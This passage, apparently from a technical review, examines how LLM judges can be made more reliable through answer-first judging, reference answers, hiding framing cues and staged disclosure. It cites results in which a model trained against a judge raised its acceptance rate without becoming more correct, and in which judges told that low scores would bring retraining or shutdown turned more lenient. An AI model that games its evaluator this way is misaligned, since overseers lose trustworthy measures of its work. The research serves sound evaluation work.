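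A developer can test the protocol on verdicts whose correctness is known by giving the judge either an objection without evidence or a quotation that exposes a real mistake. The share of verdicts that change should be close to zero after the objection and high after the quotation. Reporting only the first figure would give a perfect score to a judge that never changes a verdict.

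## Having the judge solve the task first

In answer-first judging, the LLM judge also commits early, but to its own solution of the task and not to an opinion about the candidate. The method suits tasks with one short correct answer, such as a number or a date:

1. The judge reads the task and solves it.
2. It writes its final answer in a fixed format that code can read.
3. The system stores that answer, and the judge may not change it.
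4. Code compares it with the candidate's final answer, treating forms such as "26" and "26.0" as equal.
5. The system accepts the candidate if the two match and rejects it otherwise.

Suppose a task asks how many pencils a shop has left after it buys 12 boxes of 8 and sells 70 pencils. A candidate writes that 12 × 8 is 106, subtracts 70 and answers 36. The judge's own answer is 26, so the system rejects the candidate, even if its working looks tidy.

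A recompute prompt sounds similar, but in effect it asks for ordinary reasoning before a score. It shows the judge the candidate and tells it to solve the problem itself while assessing the answer. The judge doesn't have to state its own answer in a fixed form, and no rule makes the verdict depend on that answer. It may read the line about 106 pencils, continue from there and find that 36 follows.

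Zheng and colleagues compared early versions of both methods in 2023. GPT-4 graded answers to ten math questions, with the answers in both orders, making twenty judgments per prompt. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 judgments under the standard prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the question before grading, and in 3 when it had solved the question in a separate call and received its own answer as a reference. When the candidate answers were in the prompt as it solved the question, GPT-4 often repeated exactly the mistake in the answer it was grading, even on questions it could solve when asked separately.

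### Wrong answers from a model trained against its judge

Ten questions are too few to settle much, but in July 2026 Zhou published a larger test, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, which Gozel later built on. The same small open model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school math questions and judged the answers without an answer key. Zhou trained the answering copy to produce more of the answers the judge accepted, using pairs in which the judge had accepted one answer and rejected the other. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

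The answering copy had to reply in a short format without extended reasoning, which probably explains its low accuracy. The judge got 93% right when it solved the same questions, so it was accepting many answers that it could have recognized as wrong.

Zhou then compared ways of judging the wrong answers from the trained model.

| Method | Candidate visible while the judge solves | Questions in the sample | False-positive rate |
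|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Yes | 128 | 0.719 |
| Answer-first | Yes | 128 | 0.012 |
| Answer-first | No | 1,319 | 0.010 to 0.012 |

In the smaller sample, a rate of 0.012 means the judge accepted only one or two wrong answers. The rate was nearly the same in the larger sample, where the judge also accepted 97% of the correct answers, so it wasn't rejecting everything. A Llama-3.1-8B judge improved in the same way. It accepted correct answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones under ordinary judging, but 91 points more often with answer-first judging, where its false-positive rate was 0.035.

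Adding judges or using a larger one helped much less. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge accepted 77% of the wrong answers. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55%.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge's commitment to its own answer. But the answer-first prompt differs from the recompute prompt in two ways: the judge must write its answer first, and it must base its verdict on whether the response matches that answer. With the recompute prompt, a judge could calculate 26 and still give a good score to a response of 36. Testing a prompt that requires a written answer but lets the judge choose any score would show how much the matching rule contributes.

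The judge may also need more tokens to solve a problem than to score an answer. In a later test on answers from Gemma, a Google model, the ordinary judges could write up to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the questions could write up to 2,048 and had reasoning mode on. Some of the improvement could come from the extra computation.

Answer-first judging also worked as a training signal. Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each question before seeing the model's answer, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With ordinary judging, the false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The model didn't get better at math in either case, but its scores made it look better only with ordinary judging.

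### A ceiling on false positives

If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, its solving accuracy sets a limit on how many wrong candidates it can accept. Let g be the correct answer, A a wrong candidate and S the judge's own answer. The system accepts the candidate only if S = A. Since A is wrong, a match means that S is wrong too, so

P(S = A) ≤ P(S ≠ g) = 1 − p,

where p is the judge's accuracy on these questions. In other words, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. With an accuracy of 0.93, the false-positive rate can't exceed 0.07.

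Independence matters because p usually comes from a test in which the judge solved the questions alone. If a visible candidate pulls the judge towards a wrong answer, the judge's accuracy during judging is lower than p, and the ceiling calculated from p no longer holds.

The recompute prompt's rate of 0.719 is ten times the ceiling, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently at its usual accuracy and accepting only answers that matched its own. Zhou takes this as proof of anchoring, but the rate doesn't show how the candidate answer influenced the verdict. The candidate answer may have changed the judge's solution, or the judge may have solved the problem correctly but ignored its own solution when scoring, or it may not have solved the problem at all.

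Zhou also turns the excess over the ceiling, Δ = 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649, into a minimum for the mutual information between the judge's answer and the candidate, given the question Q:

I(S; A | Q) ≥ 2Δ² ≈ 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits.

This figure assumes that every answer the judge accepts matches the judge's own. A recompute judge's score doesn't have to depend on whether the two answers match, so the figure is better read as an illustration than as a measurement of copying.

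The ceiling also holds only if the judge's accuracy is measured on the questions the candidates get wrong, which are often the harder ones. A judge that solves 93% of all questions but only 70% of those has a ceiling of 30%. The comparison of answers has to be reliable too. Code that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different rejects correct answers, and code that ignores units may accept wrong ones.

A judge that never sees the candidate can still make the same mistakes, especially if both come from the same model or from similar training data. Shared mistakes bring the false-positive rate closer to the ceiling but can't push it higher. If a judge is wrong on 7% of questions and repeats the candidate's error in half of those cases, it accepts 3.5% of wrong candidates.

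Keeping the candidate visible while the judge solves the task is riskier, because the judge may copy the candidate's mistakes. In Zhou's test, the judge wrote the correct answer 97% of the time with the candidate in view, so it copied few mistakes. But GPT-4 did copy them in Zheng and colleagues' test, and a judge may be more likely to copy when a problem is hard for it. Solving the task in a separate call, without the candidate, prevents this copying. It can also save money, since the system can store one solution and compare any number of candidates with it.

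Hiding the candidate until the judge has solved the task also protects against order and framing effects. Labels and ordering can't influence a solution the judge wrote before seeing them, and if code does the matching, they can't influence the verdict either. This is an inference from the design, because Zhou and Gozel measured wrong acceptances, not order inconsistency. However, if two candidates both reach the right answer, the method can't show which explains it better.

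### When the judge can't solve the task

A weak judge mostly does harm by rejecting correct answers. Suppose the judge solves a share p of the questions, the candidates are right on a share c, and whether one is right doesn't depend on the other. Let m be the chance that a wrong judge and a wrong candidate give the same answer. The verdict is right whenever the judge is right. When the judge is wrong, the verdict is right only if the candidate is wrong in a different way. The share of correct verdicts is therefore

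p + (1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − m).

With c = 0.7 and m = 0.3, a judge that solves 90% of the questions gives the right verdict 92% of the time. A judge that solves 40% is right only 53% of the time, which is worse than the 70% it would get by accepting every candidate. The judge has to solve at least 62% of the questions to beat accepting everything. Better candidates raise that threshold, which is a problem for anyone who uses a small model to judge a large one.

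In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models as judges and gave each its own earlier answer as a reference, which it could overrule. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, this beat ordinary reasoning only for judges that could answer more than half the questions correctly themselves. The researchers expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

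They also found that a model that can answer a question isn't necessarily a good judge of other answers to it. On MMLU-Pro questions that the judges had answered correctly, they scored 0.90 to 0.97 at recognizing correct candidate answers, but only 0.46 to 0.75 at recognizing wrong ones. Giving judges their own answers raised the correlation between solving a question and correctly judging a candidate answer by about 0.35 on average across models and tasks, after controlling for whether the candidate was right.

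In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how well a judge evaluates answers to questions that it answers incorrectly itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions. Experts then labeled 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect. In the pairwise test, the judge chose between one correct and one incorrect answer. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory choices as ties.

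The table shows agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. "Solved" and "unsolved" refer to whether the judge could answer the question itself.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, own answer | Solved, human answer | Unsolved, no reference | Unsolved, own answer | Unsolved, human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
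| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On questions they could solve, all five judges did better with their own answer in the prompt. On questions they couldn't solve, four did worse and one stayed the same. Several of these differences are within the margin of error, but the pattern is consistent with a wrong answer misleading the judge that wrote it. The results were more mixed when the judges assessed one answer at a time. Their own answer then helped three of the five on questions they could solve and two on questions they couldn't.

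In Zhou's test on code, the benefit of answer-first judging again depended on the judge's ability. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, and a judge selected one program per problem. Zhou measured the gap between the share of selected programs that the judge accepted and the share that passed hidden tests. Answer-first judging reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

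That rise could be chance, since the 95% interval around 0.588 runs from 0.506 to 0.669. But the method clearly didn't help the small judge. Most of its own solutions were wrong, and it had also written the programs it was judging, so it was likely to repeat their mistakes. The gap was 0.308 with a judge of 4 billion parameters and 0.225 with one of 14 billion, so going beyond 8 billion brought almost no further improvement.

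Programs are also harder to match than numbers because two correct programs can look completely different. In the main version of this test, the judge committed only to a sketch of its algorithm. Requiring a complete, runnable program made little difference, with gaps of 0.664 for the smallest judge and 0.197 for the largest. The ceiling assumes an exact match between answers, so it doesn't directly apply to these comparisons.

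### One success and one failure in Gozel's experiment

Gozel tested the method in an ordinary search for good programs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python programs for four small tasks, eight per round for twelve rounds, or 96 per run. Half of each program's score came from tests the search could use, and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The two best programs in each round became the starting point for the next. Gozel counted a program as wrongly approved if it scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests that never influenced the search.

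On two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to detect. The table shows the other two tasks, with two runs per method on each.

| Task | Wrongly approved, standard judging | Wrongly approved, answer-first judging | Judge's own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping or touching intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | Passed all three hidden checks |
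| Convert text such as a duration into a number | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | Passed two of three hidden checks |

In the interval task, the winning program merged 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4, although those intervals don't touch. The standard judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had its own correct solution to compare against, it no longer approved any wrong programs.

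In the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input that it should have rejected, so programs with a similar fault could earn high scores. Under standard judging, both runs had recovered by the final round and were producing fully correct programs. Under answer-first judging, one run ended with an average of 0.958 on the hidden tests. The other ended at 0.667, while the judge gave its programs an average score of 0.99.

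The judge's own solution also scored 0.667, and Gozel suggests that the search had settled on the judge's mistake. This is plausible, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because any program that fails just one of the three hidden checks scores 0.667, whichever one it is. Gozel claims only that the method can lock in the judge's error, since this happened in one of two runs.

The experiment is a demonstration on four small tasks and can't show how often the method fails. A selection rule that Gozel had fixed in advance would have excluded all four, but Gozel reported them anyway and called the rule a design error. Gozel also has a commercial interest in the topic as the founder of Evaluator Integrity, a new company that assesses automated evaluators. Gozel discloses this in the paper and provides the test suites and a record of every program, so others can check the counts. Gozel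 did not release the judge's configuration, the prompts or the search code, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to rebuild them.

### Testing the judge beforehand

Gozel proposes a pre-test in which the judge solves each task a few times and hidden tests score its solutions. Three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence for Opus. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and never solved the duration task. Gozel concludes that the pre-test predicted where answer-first judging would help and where it would backfire.

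Three attempts per task are too few to support that conclusion, and the two tasks differed by only one success. One success in three is compatible with a true solving rate from about 1% to 91%, and no success in three with a rate as high as 63%.

The result for the interval task also casts doubt on the pre-test. A developer who saw the judge fail two times out of three would probably decide against the method, yet the method worked perfectly on this task. Each run depends on whether its one stored solution is correct. If the judge really solved the task only a third of the time, two separate runs would both start from a correct solution only one time in nine.

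A pre-test of the judge's solving rate is most useful when trusted answers exist for a sample of tasks and the judge has to handle the rest. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 sample tasks, which have to resemble the tasks the judge will handle. Scoring each of the judge's solutions just before the system stores it would be more direct, but hidden tests that can do this can usually test the candidates too, so the developer hardly needs a judge.

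A model's general reputation is a poor substitute for this test. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller and cheaper than Opus, solved the interval task in all three attempts. As a standard judge, it wrongly approved only 4 of 96 programs on that task, while Opus had wrongly approved 90 and 93.

Where no trusted answers exist, the judge could solve each task several times and pass the task to a person if the answers differ. This would catch unstable answers, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

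### Checking answers without solving the task

A strong enough judge may not need to commit to its own solution first. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), small models answered each math or science problem four times. When the answers differed, a stronger model checked the reasoning behind each one and could replace the majority answer with another. The stronger model quoted the facts each solution relied on and marked whether it used them correctly, but didn't have to solve the problem first.

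This raised accuracy by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 percentage points over majority voting on three benchmarks. When the small models checked their own answers with the same prompt, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points. They approved their own reasoning far more readily than the independent checker did. The same weakness limits answer-first judging, because a model that makes a mistake when solving a task is likely to accept the same mistake when judging.

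Agrawal and colleagues also work out how strong a checker's evidence has to be before it should overturn a vote. If a candidate with v votes is correct with probability p(v), its odds are ρ(v) = p(v) / (1 − p(v)). Let Λ be how many times more likely the checker is to approve a correct answer than a wrong one. Preferring a candidate with v_c votes to the majority answer, with v_m votes, requires

Λ > ρ(v_m) / ρ(v_c).

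Suppose answers with three votes are right 75% of the time and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time. Their odds of being right are 3 and 0.25, so Λ has to be above 12. A judge that approves most of what it reads can't reach a Λ that high.

The same strong checker did better still, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points, when it reasoned freely and named the best answer, so the quotations themselves didn't produce the gain. One caveat to the whole comparison is that the checker always saw conflicting answers, a sign that at least one was wrong. Zhou's judge had no such sign because it saw only one plausible answer.

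### Supplying a reference answer

Gozel also audited the default judge settings in evaluation software from eight vendors, including DeepEval, Ragas, LangChain and OpenAI Evals. Of 27 configurations, three were for subjective tasks with no right or wrong answer. None of the other 24 used answer-first judging. Nine told the judge to work out the problem with the candidate answer in view, and a shared typo showed that all nine came from the same prompt. Thirteen gave the judge a reference answer. The audit covers default settings as of September 2026, and developers often change them.

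A judge depends less on its own ability when it has a reference answer from a trusted source. In Krumdick and colleagues' test, on questions GPT-4o couldn't solve, human-written answers raised its agreement from 0.30 to 0.83. With such a reference, the small Qwen2.5-7B could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

References can also correct a judge that is too generous. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding one changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and comparison with human labels showed that most of the changes were improvements.

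Judges without a reference can be too strict as well. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on numerical questions about research on perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of correct answers because it couldn't check statistics about the research literature. Having the judge answer first wouldn't help here, since it couldn't find the figures it would need to answer.

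The reference has to be correct, though. Krumdick and colleagues edited human-written references to contain a mistake. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement was 0.69 when they were given the original references, 0.46 when given none and 0.21 when given the faulty ones. Giving them an unrelated answer did no harm on average, so the faulty references apparently misled judges by looking relevant.

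Faulty references also occur in practice. The researchers reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found that 15 had wrong results or invalid reasoning. But model-written references can still be useful if people verify them. Agreement was 0.61 with verified GPT-4o answers, not far below the 0.69 with human-written ones. Checking a model's solution once may therefore be an easier way to get a reliable reference than writing one from scratch.

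A judge may not follow a reference even when it is correct. Lee (2026) replaced references with wrong answers and found that scores became unreliable when a reference conflicted with what the judge had learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule faulty references and reach the right verdict, but a judge that does this might also overrule a correct reference. For short answers, code can do the matching so that the judge cannot overrule the reference. Most of the configurations with a reference in Gozel's audit lack this safeguard, because the judge still gives the verdict after reading the reference.

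### Tasks without a single right answer

Exact matching doesn't work for an essay, a summary or advice. Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of open-ended questions, uses a related prompt, which *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reproduces. The judge writes its own answer before comparing two others with it. However, the prompt already contains both candidates, so they can influence the judge's answer, and the judge can choose either candidate regardless of what it wrote.

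When a task has many acceptable answers, solving it first can make the judge less accurate, because a good response may differ from the judge's own answer in every detail. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested the effect of giving judges a reference answer. On tasks with only one acceptable answer, the reference raised balanced accuracy, which weights right and wrong answers equally, from 0.645 to 0.919. On summaries, which can be written in many acceptable ways, it led the judge to criticize more error-free sentences, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. A judge's own essay or summary would probably cause the same problem, since it is also just one of many acceptable versions.

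Some open-ended tasks contain a part that can be right or wrong. In *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, the judge works through the statute and determines the outcome of a case before reading the answer's conclusion. A system could lock that outcome, compare it with the answer's conclusion, and then judge the quality of the argument separately. To enforce this order, the system would have to leave the answer out of the first call to the judge.

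When no part of the answer can be matched, the judge can commit to criteria instead, or, for code, to a test. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), the judge examines a program, gives a verdict and submits a small generator that produces one test input. A separate system runs the program on that input and compares its output with that of a reference solution. If the outputs differ, the judge has proved that the program is wrong without writing a correct one. Failing to find such an input doesn't prove that the program is right, and the comparison still needs a trusted solution.

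The judge's tests are useful only if something runs them. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* found that superficial features such as variable names, comments and formatting changed judges' scores for code that worked equally well. The judges remained biased even when the prompt told them to write test cases before scoring.

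## Keeping framing cues out of the record

Telling a judge to write tests or notes first can't protect it from a cue it can already see. The cue can influence what the judge writes and then influence the verdict as well. Let X be the source, C a cue with no bearing on quality, such as a label or an earlier score, R the record and v the verdict. Then

P(v | X, C) = Σ P(R | X, C) × P(v | R, X, C),

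where the sum runs over all possible records. The cue appears in both terms. A system can take it out of the term for the record by having the judge write its notes in a call that never receives the cue. Taking it out of the term for the verdict requires a final call that doesn't receive the cue either, or one that manages to ignore it.

### One cue, two arrangements

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 5, and an answer needs a 4 to pass. The question is why leaves change color in autumn. The answer correctly says that the green pigment breaks down and reveals yellow ones, but omits the red pigment that some trees produce. The system also holds a message: "This answer was revised after a low score."

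If the judge reads the message before taking notes, it may look for whatever caused the low score. Suppose it writes "still omits the red pigment, a serious gap" and gives a 3. Hiding the message from the final call no longer helps, because the record already contains its framing in "still" and "serious". Checking the notes against the answer wouldn't reveal the problem, since the answer does omit the red pigment.

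If the judge takes notes before it sees the message, it might write "explains the green and yellow pigments correctly; does not mention red". The message can't have affected that sentence. A final call that sees only the source and the notes might then give a 4. But the message can still affect the verdict if the system shows it before the final call. The judge can decide that the missing pigment must have been the reason for the low score, and still give a 3.

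### Opposite wordings of one question

Some cues are in the question itself. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges the same question in opposite forms, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A consistent judge says yes to one and no to the other. The researchers used 1,000 items each for truthfulness, toxicity and grammar, and 300 for jailbreak detection, where the judge decides whether a reply gives usable help with a forbidden goal.

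The table shows the percentage of contradictory answers for some of the judges.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
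| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 |

GPT-5-mini had the lowest average contradiction rate of the 14 judges and Llama-3.2-1B the highest. A judge that answers at random contradicts itself half the time, so Llama-3.2-1B's rate of 91.6% means it nearly always gave the same answer to both forms. Qwen2.5-14B was consistent on grammar but not on toxicity, so a developer can't assume that a judge consistent on one task will be consistent on another. The Llama models leaned towards yes and OpenAI's models towards no. Some of the contradictions may be noise, because the researchers couldn't turn off random sampling for every model.

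Hwang and colleagues had the judges reason step by step before every verdict and found that the judges often defended contradictory verdicts with flawed reasoning, so reasoning first didn't remove the effect. The study had no comparison in which the judges gave only a verdict, so we can't tell whether reasoning first made the effect smaller.

A judge needs a question to answer, so a system can't withhold the cue in the question's wording. It can balance that cue by asking the question in both forms and accepting only answers that agree, as the swap test does for order.

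### Telling the judge what is at stake

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told judges what their scores would lead to. Three open models each labeled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for 18,240 judgments in total. The neutral prompt mentioned no consequences. Of the other three, one said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, another said that such models would be permanently shut down, and the third said that models with consistently high scores would reach millions of users.

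In the headline result, the share of subtly harmful answers labeled unsafe fell by 9.8 percentage points. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, judging answers from the safety benchmark HarmBench, labeled 33.1% unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the deployment prompt about reaching millions of users. The researchers had expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter. Warnings about the consequences of low scores lowered detection on HarmBench by at most 7.1 points. The appendix reports a larger drop on ordinary questions, where DeepSeek-V3 labeled 73.8% of flawed answers unsafe under the neutral prompt and 61.3% under the deployment prompt, but this result is based on only 80 answers.

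Most of the changes were much smaller. Across the two safety benchmarks, the share of answers called unsafe fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each judge and prompt, but the detailed figures in their appendix average 0.3 to 2.6. Some of the leniency was an improvement, since Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 7.3% of harmless HarmBench answers, down from 10.0%. The study did not test an equally long but irrelevant message, so any text marked "important context" might have had a similar effect.

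The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for keywords that would show it had considered the consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgments and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. That fits other evidence that judges rarely mention the labels that sway them, but a count of zero is suspicious. The keywords include ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear occasionally in reasoning about dangerous instructions. The search may not have worked as intended, and it covered only one judge.

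### Showing the judge an earlier score

The cue in the leaf example comes from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions: no metadata, a note that the text was a revision, and a note that also gave the attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random one below the passing mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text. The 192,000 calls produced 185,271 usable scores.

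The table compares full metadata with none.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
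| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for seven of the eight models, though only slightly for two of them. Claude and GPT-4.1 had the largest drops, so capable models were not more resistant.

In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with full metadata. It made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Anchoring would have pulled the new score down further after a 1.0, so the judge may instead have been reacting to being told that the text had failed before. On a summarization task, however, the same model gave higher scores when the earlier score was higher.

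The researchers tested two remedies on that summarization task. In one, they told GPT-4.1 to analyze each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard earlier scores and revision metadata.

| Instructions | Average score, no metadata | Average score, full metadata | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Analysis before the score | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
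| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither remedy reduced the effect, and written analysis made it larger. The middle columns show that analysis raised the score without metadata but hardly changed the score with it. The warning raised both scores and brought the one with metadata back above the passing mark. These results come from one model and one text.

The warning worked better on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories and sometimes saw an incorrect earlier label. On 219 messages, the incorrect label lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% under the standard instructions and from 68.0% to 62.6% when the analysis came first. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the judge saw the label.

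In all three studies, the judge saw the cue before it began to reason, so none of them tests a record written without the cue. They show only that reasoning doesn't reliably cancel a visible cue. Reasoning can still help against some cues. With thinking mode on, the small Qwen3 judge was less affected by irrelevant remarks about the author.

### Why "ignore it" is a weak instruction

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) measures how well a model can act as if it didn't know something. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, in 65 scenarios. The researchers varied the person's race and gender, and measured how far each answer was from the model's answer to the same scenario without those details. They measured this distance in log-odds,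 the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

| What the model received | Distance from blind answer, GPT-4.1 | Distance from blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

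Every instruction to disregard the details moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave without seeing those details. The instructions reduced some of the systematic favoritism towards particular groups, but also changed how readily the models said yes in general.

Sending the redacted scenario to a fresh copy of the model solves this because that copy has never seen the details. Christian and Mazor let the models send these requests themselves, but GPT-4.1 did so in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender. In a third of those requests, it left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. When the models were given answers from correctly blinded copies, they mostly deferred to those answers. None of these decisions involved judging answers, but the results suggest that the system around an LLM judge should remove the cue and start a new call, rather than rely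 on the judge to do either.

### Staged disclosure in forensic science

Forensic examiners face a similar problem. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which people compared an unknown offender's face with three possible matches. They more often picked the person described as having committed similar crimes, even though the researchers had assigned that description at random.

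Laboratories can withhold a suspect's criminal record from a fingerprint examiner, but the examiner needs the suspect's fingerprints to compare them with the print from the crime scene. An examiner who studies the suspect's fingerprints first may start to see their features in a smudged print from the scene.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, written with four colleagues:

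1. The examiner analyzes the trace from the crime scene without seeing the reference material from the suspect.
2. The examiner documents the analysis and states how confident they are in it.
3. Only then does the examiner see the reference material and compare the two.
4. The examiner may revise the original analysis only within limits, and must document every change.

An earlier version, sequential unmasking, allowed any number of changes as long as examiners recorded them. Dror and colleagues objected that recording a biased change reveals it but doesn't prevent it. They suggested capping the number of changes, or allowing additions but no deletions. Another option is to let examiners revise tentative findings but require a colleague's blind review before they change confident ones.

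The procedure is meant to prevent circular reasoning, in which the suspect's print shapes the reading of the trace and the trace then appears to confirm the match. Such reasoning contributed to the FBI's mistaken match in 2004 of the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory later put more emphasis on a linear approach, partly in response to an official review of the case.

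An expanded version covers other kinds of expert judgment. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should begin with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. A forensic pathologist, for instance, should examine the body before reading anything else about the case.

### A test in which late disclosure didn't help

The most direct test of staged disclosure found no benefit, though the reasoning behind it is plausible. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, mostly without experience in risk assessment, to judge how likely a convicted sex offender was to reoffend. Participants first filled in a standard risk scale, which indicated below-average risk. They then said whether their own estimate was higher, lower or the same.

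Some participants also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim. Of those who never saw these details, 48% departed from the scale's result, nearly always upwards. The proportion was 76% for those who read the details before using the scale and 72% for those who read them afterwards. The data were about 7.5 times more likely if late disclosure had no benefit than if it had one. That ratio fell to 2.75 after the researchers excluded people who had filled in the scale incorrectly.

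The design explains much of this result. Before giving their estimate, all participants learned what the scale shows when people fill it in correctly. Everyone therefore had the same accurate record, whatever they had read beforehand. In terms of the equation above, the experiment removed differences in the record and tested only the final step, where the irrelevant details could still affect the estimate. The result matches the leaf example, in which a judge with clean notes still lowers its score once it sees the message.

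Two proponents of the expanded method, Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, objected that the method calls for excluding irrelevant information rather than showing it later. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere replied that psychological experts get little guidance on which information to use, so they probably often rely on irrelevant details. They agreed that other parts of the method, such as documenting each change, still need testing and that future studies should use experts.

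The developer of an LLM judge usually has more control over the information used than a court psychologist does, because the developer's system assembles each prompt. The developer can leave irrelevant cues out permanently and needs staged disclosure only for information that is both relevant and potentially biasing.

### The equivalent for an LLM judge

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) suggests a limited commit-then-judge protocol but doesn't test it. A judge would rate the final answer of a group of AI agents before seeing what the other agents said, then read their remarks and report whether its rating changes. In the paper's experiments, six judges rated identical answers with and without those remarks. On one benchmark, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the other agents had all been right and lower ratings when they had all been wrong. Four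 of the other judges did the opposite, so averaging across judges would have hidden much of the effect.

Adding the safeguards from forensic science gives the following procedure:

1. The developer sorts everything in the prompt into the source, context that the verdict needs, and cues that have no bearing on quality. Code deletes the cues.
2. In one call, the judge reads the task, the candidate, the rubric and any needed context that is unlikely to bias it. It writes notes with quotations and a confidence level for each note, but no verdict.
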